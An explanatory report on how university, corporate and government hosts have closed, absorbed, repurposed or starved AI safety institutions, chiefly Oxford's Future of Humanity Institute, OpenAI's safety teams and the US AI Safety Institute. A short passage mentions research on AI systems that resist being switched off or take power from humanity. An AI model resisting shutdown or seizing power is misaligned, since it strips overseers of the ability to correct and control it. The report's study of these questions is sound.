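# Why AI safety institutions have proven fragile under university, corporate and political hosts

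## What a host controls and how a safety institution can fail

An AI safety institution is an organisation, centre or standing team whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include AI models helping people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Some institutions do technical research on how to control such systems. Others test new models for dangerous abilities before public release, or work on law and policy. Nearly all are small, and most have worked inside much larger organisations.

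The host is the larger body that employs the institution's staff, holds its money or gives it its mandate. It may be a university faculty, an AI company or a government department. A charity with its own staff and bank account has no host, although a single donor can have much the same power over it. Since 2020, hosts of all three kinds have closed safety institutions, dissolved them into other teams, rewritten their purpose or left them short of what they needed to work.

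### Why safety work has a host

Universities offered prestige and a payroll when hardly anyone else would. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that academic funders prefer subjects with an established reputation, a track record and a clear home discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group founded at Oxford by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, began with none of these. Being at Oxford partly made up for this. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that at the university "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule".

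AI companies offer pay that governments struggle to match, and their staff can work on unreleased models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

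Governments can offer standing instead. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a private charity would find hard to arrange.

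The agreements are voluntary, and no statute establishes the centre or sets out its powers. A minister or president acting alone cannot abolish a body that is established by statute. A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law, and the House science committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026.

### What a host can withhold

Employment contracts are the most important thing a host controls, because an institute cannot operate without staff. In late 2023 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. The faculty did not have to dismiss anyone, because the staff were on short contracts. Sandberg counts short contracts among the institute's strengths, since they let it part with people who did not fit, and firing someone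 at Oxford is close to impossible.

A host can also control the right to raise and spend money, even when the money comes from an outside funder. The Oxford faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given the institute £13.3 million two years earlier. By Sandberg's account, which gives the institute's side, much of that grant went unspent because the faculty would not or could not process the hiring. Whoever was at fault, an institute can spend a grant held by its host only as fast as the host allows.

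Technical work is often limited by computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team never got anything close to this and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them added that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% of the total every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, supported the claim of a shortage when he said publicly on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but the details rest on the anonymous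 sources alone.

Similarly, under a voluntary testing agreement, the developer decides whether to give outside testers access to its own model.

A host that created an institution by its own decision can change the institution's name and mandate the same way. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", but the mandate still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The new duties included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

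The least visible thing a host controls is legal identity. A team inside a university or company is usually not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease, employ anyone or receive a grant in its own name. It can also lose control of small things, as the Future of Humanity Institute did in 2022 when it lost the ability to update its own website. A team can gain its own legal identity by spinning out into a separate organisation. The institute's AI governance team, its largest, did this in 2021 to get away from the faculty's administrative restrictions, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

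### Four outcomes, and the trouble with counting them

The plainest failure is closure, in which the institution ceases to exist and its staff leave or lose their jobs, as happened at Oxford in 2024. In absorption, the host dissolves the team but moves its people or tasks to other teams. OpenAI did this to Superalignment in May 2024, when it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Repurposing keeps the institution but changes its name, mandate or priorities. Starvation leaves all three unchanged but denies the institution staff, money, computing power or access.

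Limits on an institution's hiring or resources can lead to its closure. The Oxford faculty froze hiring about four years before the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and the Superalignment team was short of chips before OpenAI dissolved it. Dating a failure by the final announcement therefore tends to place it too late.

Counting only closures also misses most of the damage. The count would include the Oxford institute but leave out Superalignment, whose remaining members still had jobs at OpenAI, and the US centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes the US centre's condition in November 2026. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute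 was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

FedScoop reports the same $10 million for each of the two previous fiscal years, so the budget was already small before the institute dropped "safety" from its name. A host can underfund an institution without any hostility by keeping its budget flat while its work grows, as happened here. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year, although his bill would provide $20 million.

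The White House connection could help or harm the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October 2026 that three of the centre's senior officials would move there, with a White House official blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear political control over the findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

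Treating every reorganisation as a failure, by contrast, would overstate how fragile safety institutions are. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work on biological and cyber risks. No job losses have been reported.

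There is a reasonable case for moving risk analysts from a central office into engineering teams. They may catch problems earlier there, whereas a central office can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. But after such a move, no single team sees all the risks together, and outsiders have no named team to hold responsible. In August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical level. Somebody there could therefore still slow a model, but TNW points out that the company has not said who.

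A new name can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean a new mandate. By October 2026 the US centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order in late September had required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order defines both terms as covering the same technologies. The centre's second renaming probably follows from that order. If so, only the vocabulary changed, and anyone counting new names would find two repurposings when only the one in 2025 altered the mandate. Counting upheavals in this way would also treat the 2021 spin-out from Oxford as a loss, although the team went on to do well on its own.

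An institution's failure is better judged by what happened to its work than by its organisation chart. If about as many people continue the work, with similar resources and with someone still able to object to a release, the host has mostly just reorganised. If the staff, the resources or the ability to object has been greatly reduced, the institution has at least partly failed. Telling these cases apart takes judgement and facts that are often private, which is one reason to treat any closure rate with some care.

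### Why control follows from supply

Organisation theorists explain this kind of power with resource dependence theory. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that an organisation is surrounded by other organisations with their own aims, any of which can constrain it by controlling something vital to its operation. They took their definition of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson: A has power over B to the extent that A controls a resource that B values and cannot get elsewhere. A supplier therefore has little power if it has many competitors or if what it supplies is trivial. A may also depend on B. The most important resources are money and physical goods, information, and social legitimacy, though legitimacy matters mainly when whoever confers it also controls one of the others.

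Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011 and found that the vast majority cited it only in passing. Pfeffer himself had complained ten years earlier that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. The evidence largely supported the testable predictions that researchers did draw from it, which concerned mergers, joint ventures, shared board members and the replacement of executives. These predictions are mostly about separate firms, so applying the theory to a team inside a larger organization is an extension, though a natural one.

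A hosted team is close to the extreme case. A manufacturer that dislikes its steel supplier can look for another, but an institute inside a faculty cannot find its staff another employer and still be part of that faculty. The theory also explains why the Future of Humanity Institute's large grant did so little to protect it. The institute could have found money elsewhere, but only its host could give it permission to hire.

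Superalignment depended on OpenAI for chips on a scale that few other organisations could have supplied. Its bargaining power rested largely on one person, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Kahn's sources described him as the only team member with enough political capital to argue for the team's share of chips. Most of them said its access got worse after he voted to remove the chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work, but one said the team had trouble getting chips from the start.

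The US centre depends on the administration for its money and mandate and on the companies for their models, and either could stop the testing. The two may make conflicting demands, which Pfeffer and Salancik saw as normal for organisations, but their demands can also align. OpenAI, whose models the centre may test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

A funder has a narrower kind of power. It controls a charity's income for the next year, but the charity keeps its own board and bank account, and the funder cannot let its employment contracts lapse or reassign its researchers. Where no other donor would step in, both of Emerson's conditions hold and the charity is about as dependent as a university institute, except that it can use its runway, the time it can operate on the money it already holds, to look for another funder. A funder may also disappear for reasons unrelated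 to the charity, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

We can tell who could end an institution's work by looking at whom it depends on, but not who will end it or when. Oxford's philosophy faculty held the same powers over the Future of Humanity Institute for some fifteen years before it imposed the freeze.

The cases that follow are these:

- 2005 to 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford
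- From 2012: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and other university centres at Oxford and Berkeley
- 2023 to 2026: OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness teams
- The 2020s: safety and ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic
- 2025 to 2026: the US AI Safety Institute under its later names
- From 2023: the UK AI Security Institute and, a year later, the EU AI Office
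- 2022: the FTX Future Fund, with other charities that depend on one funder

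## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute started as a three-year project. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned writer about the future, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation at the time. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, asked the university's development office to spend some of it on research into humanity's long-term prospects. His new institute received a small portion, enough to employ a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024).

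The institute sat in the philosophy faculty, but it had a second patron inside Oxford. Martin's money reached it through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which brings together researchers from across the university. Martin argued for the institute whenever he visited, and the school supported its policy work. The school gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million over the next two years. Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and stayed to the end, puts the school's share of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 at 60%. About 20% came from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. Private donors gave the rest.

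### From three researchers to forty staff

In its first years the institute had to look like an ordinary research group. It employed three researchers besides Bostrom, took on some topics mainly because they could get funding, and had outside faculty members on its appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done more to meet the terms of grants than to further the institute's own aims. But the philosophy faculty valued papers, so the shortage of money probably helped the institute's relations with its host.

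AI became a major subject at the institute partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The institute had also hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

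Larger donations followed. Elon Musk gave £1 million for AI research in 2015, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and became the institute's most important funder.

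The institute's 2018 grant was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received, but more than half of the potential £13.3 million depended on the institute's ability to hire. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a donation of "up to" that amount, with £6 million committed up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff.

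The institute hired quickly for a while. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, in an office so full that research meetings were standing room only. It had teams on AI governance and biological threats, and a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to work out what to study. By Ough's account, it had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and most of its people were not philosophers.

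This growth changed the institute's position inside Oxford. Martin had died in 2013 and the school's funding had ended by 2015, so the institute now depended mainly on a foundation with no place in the university. Niel Bowerman, the assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The foundation's money came with few conditions, and once the institute no longer had to seek academic grants, it had less reason to produce the kind of work the faculty valued.

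### Hiring and spending through the faculty

All of this money had to pass through the university's administration before the institute could use it. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had volunteered to do office work at the institute, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account, even though the funder and the university had both approved the grant before he started. Staff jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, and Flynn later confirmed in a comment under Sandberg's report that the number was literal. The episode shows that the university's formal approval did little on its own to get the money to the institute, though it doesn't show who was to blame for the delay.

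The pandemic made such delays more harmful. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave in 2020. He wanted to expand it to produce medium-range global forecasts, which could have warned governments about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered a grant, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Ough, in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), quotes Kulveit's explanation that universities process grants on a different timescale from a crisis. Kulveit came to worry that the same mismatch would arise with other risks the institute studied.

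Ordinary procedure was enough to cause this, even if nobody was hostile. The grant was for work between the first and second waves, so the difficulty probably arose before the freeze on hiring and fundraising took hold.

Hiring was hard for similar reasons. The institute wanted people from many disciplines, but Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior staff whose home discipline was not philosophy. The university also made it difficult to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. The institute had to pay new staff within Oxford's pay structure, however much its donors were willing to spend.

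The institute coped by finding unusually able administrators and letting them overwork. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Flynn, who saw this, wrote that such sacrifices had terrible consequences for people's health and family lives, and he didn't want others to imitate them. The overwork also left the institute reliant on a few exhausted people to make up for a process it could not change.

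Sandberg doesn't say how much of the 2018 grant was unspent. One anonymous commenter inferred from his report that the institute had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but that estimate assumes the full £13.3 million had already been paid. The foundation may never have paid out some of the money earmarked for recruitment. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute at over $20 million by July 2022, but this total doesn't show how much the institute could use.

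### The freeze

Accounts of the hiring freeze differ slightly on when it began and who imposed it. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement dates it to 2020 and attributes it to the faculty. Ough dates it to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, of which the faculty is a part. He also reports that the freeze eased occasionally after negotiation, which fits Sandberg's mention of hiring "freezes". Some recollections place the start in 2021, perhaps because people who had received offers before the freeze were still arriving that autumn. The institute most likely lost its general permission to recruit in late 2020 and then had to negotiate each exception.

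Even a partial freeze could shrink the institute quickly because its contracts were short, usually two or three years. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of staff were offered an extension. At that rate, a team of 40 that could not recruit would fall to about 12 within three years, even if nobody resigned.

People also left voluntarily. The AI governance team spun out in 2021, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. When Singh left in June 2022, headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a seconded administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

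The institute asked its donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. The foundation's gift was the largest in the faculty's history, but it was for the institute, and a faculty that did not much value the institute's work had little to lose if the money stopped.

### One director

The institute relied heavily on Bostrom to deal with the university, but by all accounts he spent little time doing so. He had designed the institute to protect its researchers from distraction, and he protected himself from it too. He worked mostly at night and spent half of each year in Montreal with his family. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, remembered knocking on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. Colleagues admired his mind, and many credited him with the institute's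 intellectual success. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a deeply political setting.

The risk of relying on one person became plain in January 2023. A critic had found a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself, apologized and repudiated it. The university suspended him while it and the faculty investigated.

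During the suspension Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with the institute. His staff wanted to know where they stood, but by their account the university refused to discuss this with anyone but the director. For several months nobody could negotiate on the institute's behalf. The effect on research is harder to judge. Ough reports that seminars were already tailing off before the suspension, and many of the staff had gone. The suspension mainly stopped the institute's contact with the university, at a time when its survival depended on that contact.

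After the investigation, the university told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to his duties, and within a few months the faculty decided not to renew the institute's remaining contracts.

### The rescue plans

The staff had anticipated some of this in 2019, when they held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute's existence. According to Ough's book, many of them suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Another worry on the list was that too much of the institute's research ended up in private documents and had no wider effect. The list itself also seems to have stayed private and had no wider effect.

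In the institute's last years, its senior staff discussed several ways to resolve its difficulties. One was for Bostrom to keep control of research while a chief executive took over management. This would have addressed the main complaint about how he ran the institute, and an experienced manager might have repaired relations with the faculty. No published account explains why this did not happen. Hiring an outside candidate would presumably have required the faculty's permission, which the institute could not get.

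Two other plans would have kept the institute at Oxford under a different host, either one of the university's self-governing colleges or the Faculty of Physics. Talks with Physics took place, and staff suspected that the philosophy faculty sabotaged the transfer. Ough reports this only as their suspicion, and the university has not given its version. The college plan seems to have gone no further than discussion.

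Leaving Oxford was the only option that did not require another part of the university to take in the institute. The governance team had already shown that leaving could work, but the institute's staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, as the rules and restrictions multiplied. The institute was then near its largest and had a major grant. By 2023, far fewer people were left to join a spin-out. A company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered that August, according to a reader's comment under Sandberg's report, and Bostrom's website listed him as its principal researcher after the institute closed. The company gave him somewhere to continue his own work but did not replace the institute.

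The end was abrupt for some of those who remained. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted the AI researcher Lewis Hammond at his desk, told him that the institute was closing and asked for his computer back. Bostrom, who was working on a book in the Alps, had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out" and said the news came as a relief.

### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has never given a specific reason in public for closing the institute. In a statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It recognised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Nearly everything we know about the dispute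 therefore comes from the institute's side.

Bostrom says the university told him privately that the reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. The explanation is plausible for the years of growth, when a small faculty had to process appointments and grants for a body bigger than itself. Even Sandberg concedes that the faculty's capacity for hiring was limited. The explanation is weaker for the closure in 2024, when far fewer staff remained.

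Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty could evidently accommodate some new work on AI. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since a lab with different people may be easier to run.

Every former staff member Ough spoke to thought the faculty meant the freeze and related measures to stifle the institute's work, and several said relations worsened after Timpson became chair. Flynn concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." The ban on fundraising is the best evidence for this view, because neglect alone would not have produced it. But an overstretched faculty might also have wanted fewer new grants to administer, and the staff's belief about the faculty's motives is not proof of them.

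Bostrom's explanation is mostly about culture. He told Ough that the faculty thought in terms of hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later, while the institute needed to change direction quickly. He has also complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute.

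Cotton-Barratt suggested in a comment under Sandberg's report that the institute had gained prestige from Oxford and would have given back more in the long run. If so, the faculty had to take on the administrative work immediately for a benefit that might arrive decades later, and that it might never recognise by its own standards. This may help explain why it turned away a famous institute that covered its own costs. Dislike of the subject alone can't explain the decision, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, stayed open longer in the same faculty.

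Other insiders put much of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an administrator at the institute, thought Bostrom's poor management of that relationship was probably the biggest cause of the closure. He wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences Ough describes were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty was left paying the monthly charges.

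Ó hÉigeartaigh did not put all the blame on one side. He believed he had partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Martin School during his time, at least temporarily. He also objected to the institute praising administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. But his direct experience came from the earlier years, and he accepted that the damage might later have been beyond repair. Flynn, who also dealt with the faculty, blamed Oxford far more.

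Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 supports part of this criticism. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who did not invest in communicating with his staff. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Cotton-Barratt meant the letter to help, but it reached the faculty through someone else, and Bostrom says it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

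Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion in a section of his report headed "Where we failed". He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics and in personal ties with the faculty. Several times it made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. It also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Sandberg had reason to defend the institute, so his admissions are more convincing than either side's complaints.

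The short contracts may have made the problem worse. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who commented on the report, pointed out that such contracts deter mid-career academics, who would have to give up permanent posts. These academics might have known better how to get along with a faculty and might have had friends in it.

Later scandals explain at most part of the closure. Bostrom asked the university whether the 1996 email had contributed to it, and by his account the university said no. The dates partly support this, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. The freeze also began well before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which embarrassed the institute and other groups close to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The scandals may have made Oxford less willing to rescue the institute, but they cannot explain why it needed rescuing.

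The most likely explanation is a real difference in values combined with years of careless diplomacy. The difference mattered little while the institute was small, but it caused serious problems for both sides once the institute had 40 staff and a grant that it could spend only by hiring more people. A more attentive director might have won exceptions or found another host in time.

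## Other university centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

The Future of Humanity Institute's dispute with its faculty may not be typical of how universities treat such work. Four other centres help to test this: a second institute in the same Oxford faculty, a centre at Cambridge, the AI governance team that left Oxford in 2021, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. All four took large sums from private donors, so donor money alone can't explain why some did better than others.

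### A neighbour in the same faculty

The closest comparison is the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018. It studied how to do the most good, counting everyone's interests impartially. It was only partly a safety institution, because AI was just one of its subjects. Its philosophers worked on how to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off, and on whether AI could take power from humanity. One of them, David Thorstad, published a paper against the hypothesis that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence.

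The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, shared offices with the Future of Humanity Institute and had some of the same funders. A former Future of Humanity Institute researcher wrote online that the Global Priorities Institute kept recruiting long after their own institute had lost permission to do so. One reader had attributed the Future of Humanity Institute's freeze to a pause in hiring across Oxford during the pandemic. Another suggestion was that an outside charity, the Forethought Foundation, was helping the Global Priorities Institute get around the faculty. The researcher replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of its staff were university employees. If that is right, the faculty was willing to process appointments for one institute while refusing them to the other.

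This makes a university-wide cause unlikely, but the two institutes differed in more than their conduct. The Global Priorities Institute looked much more like part of a philosophy faculty. Its staff published in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies*, and it lists 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures, and a programme for aspiring economists whose alumni went on to Stanford, MIT and other leading universities. Other philosophers at the university could judge most of this work by ordinary academic standards.

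The Global Priorities Institute also changed directors without a crisis. The philosopher Hilary Greaves led it first, followed by Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* describes Vivalt's plans to add more empirical economics and expand into psychology. When she resigned for personal reasons, her colleague Adam Bales became acting director.

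The institute still closed at the end of July 2025, and its closing page gives no reason. Before she left, Vivalt wrote that funding was less plentiful than it had been, though she denied that the institute relied on one funder as heavily as outsiders supposed. She was answering questions about a new research agenda, so her remark does not establish why the institute closed.

Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to the institute, totalling £2,395,000, for its operating costs. The money went through Oxford and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. The second route may have spared the institute some of the delays its neighbour suffered.

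The faculty, the funders or the institute's own staff may have decided to close it. The closure is evidence that Oxford was a bad host only if the faculty made the decision. Good relations and conventional research seem to have let the institute keep working when its neighbour could not, but to have been either insufficient to prevent its closure or irrelevant to it.

### Cambridge and the master's degree

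The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies threats that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including AI, engineered diseases and environmental damage. Its subject is as unusual as the Future of Humanity Institute's, but its founders were better placed. According to CSER's *About us*, they were Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, who held a named chair in philosophy at Cambridge; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Rees and Price were already among the most senior people in their university, unlike Bostrom in 2005.

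The three founded the centre in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, and it then grew to a full-time team of fourteen. In 2016 it launched a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million to spend over ten years. Since 2023 both have been part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre that works on "human-inspired" AI.

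A small centre that joins a larger institute can teach and raise money jointly with neighbours who have similar interests. Joining also adds a layer of management between the centre and the university, and would make a merger easier if money ran short. So far the Cambridge centre has kept its own name, director and subject.

Its leadership has been less secure than this suggests. The centre needed a $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with AI risk, to fund a full five-year director's post. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes recruitment as impossible without the grant, though a donor may overstate the importance of its own gift. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023. He succeeded Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former Future of Humanity Institute administrator, who had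 been interim director and stayed at CSER to work on AI governance.

By November 2024 Connelly was leaving for a senior post at Columbia, and the centre was advertising for a replacement. The post was initially for one year, full-time or part-time, and could be a secondment. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the year would give the centre time to make the case for a permanent director, "conditional on the success of CSER's new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience", a master's degree. The new director would also lead efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

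Twelve years after its founding, the centre still had no permanent director's post and had to work to secure its future at Cambridge, though the advertisement shows that this might change.

A university has more reason to keep a centre that teaches a degree than one that depends only on research grants. When a grant ends, the university can easily let the research contracts lapse, but it has to go on teaching the students it has admitted. A degree also brings in fees and needs lecturers. The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's staff list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, includes an Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience, which is also the name of the degree. Teaching posts like this one usually last longer than research contracts, and the people in them get to know the colleagues who sit on university committees.

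The degree was still new in late 2024, so it can't explain why the centre survived its first twelve years. The founders' standing is a more likely explanation. The degree also doesn't guarantee the centre's future. Cambridge has tied the director's post to the degree's success, so poor student recruitment could weaken the centre's position.

The succession of directors is harder to assess. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at Helsinki, took over in March 2025, according to *Sonja Amadae*, her staff profile at the Institute for Technology and Humanity. She was still in the job in May 2026, when a news item on the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* page introduced her as the centre's "new Director". She had therefore stayed beyond the initial year, though the post had not necessarily become permanent. The Institute still counted the centre among its three in September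 2026.

A centre that can replace its director is clearly safer than one that only its director can represent, as was the case at the Future of Humanity Institute in early 2023. But the Cambridge centre has found its recent directors at other universities, as the Global Priorities Institute did with Vivalt. People with a permanent job elsewhere can risk a short contract, but they can also leave easily. Connelly stayed for less than a third of the post's intended five years. An outsider on a short contract has little time to build the personal ties with a faculty that Bostrom neglected.

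### The team that left

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Sandberg attributes its departure from the Future of Humanity Institute to the faculty's administrative restrictions. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more immediate cause. GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told the team that he could not hold both jobs and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his university appointment.

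The two accounts are compatible. The team had already considered setting up a non-profit because it would involve much less administrative work, and because most of the team's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Oxford's bureaucracy gave the team a reason to leave, and Dafoe's job offer determined when it left. Even then, several Future of Humanity Institute staff needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation.

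Oxford had a reasonable case for refusing the dual appointment. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has a large financial interest in how governments regulate AI, one of the subjects the team studied. A reader of the announcement asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study regulation impartially. GovAI replied that it was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest.

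At its relaunch, Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel ran the organisation as acting director. By early 2026 Dafoe was on neither its board nor its senior leadership team. Leaving Oxford had freed the team from a rule that hindered its work, but it then had to write and enforce its own rules on the same problem.

GovAI also lost its legal home and relaunched under the temporary fiscal sponsorship of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford-based charity. In such an arrangement, an established charity receives and manages money for a group that cannot yet do so itself. The team had in effect replaced a reluctant host with a friendly one. Its first office after the relaunch was in the same building as the two Oxford institutes.

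GovAI did not become fully independent until well after 2021. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", and its first audit covered the accounts for 2024. Other teams planning to leave a university may need a sponsor for several years.

GovAI has grown quickly since it relaunched with a core team of about ten. At the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff in permanent and visiting posts, up from 30 at the start of the year, and six more were about to join. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications. It moved its British office to London in April 2025 and at the end of the year was setting up an office in Washington.

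Some of this growth would probably have happened anywhere, because governments and companies wanted far more advice on AI after 2022. But under Oxford's freeze the team could not have hired the people to provide it.

GovAI now has to pay for and manage what a university would otherwise provide. It has its own recruiters, personnel team and general counsel, and about 40% of its spending in 2025 went on premises and operating costs instead of staff. Some of that was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

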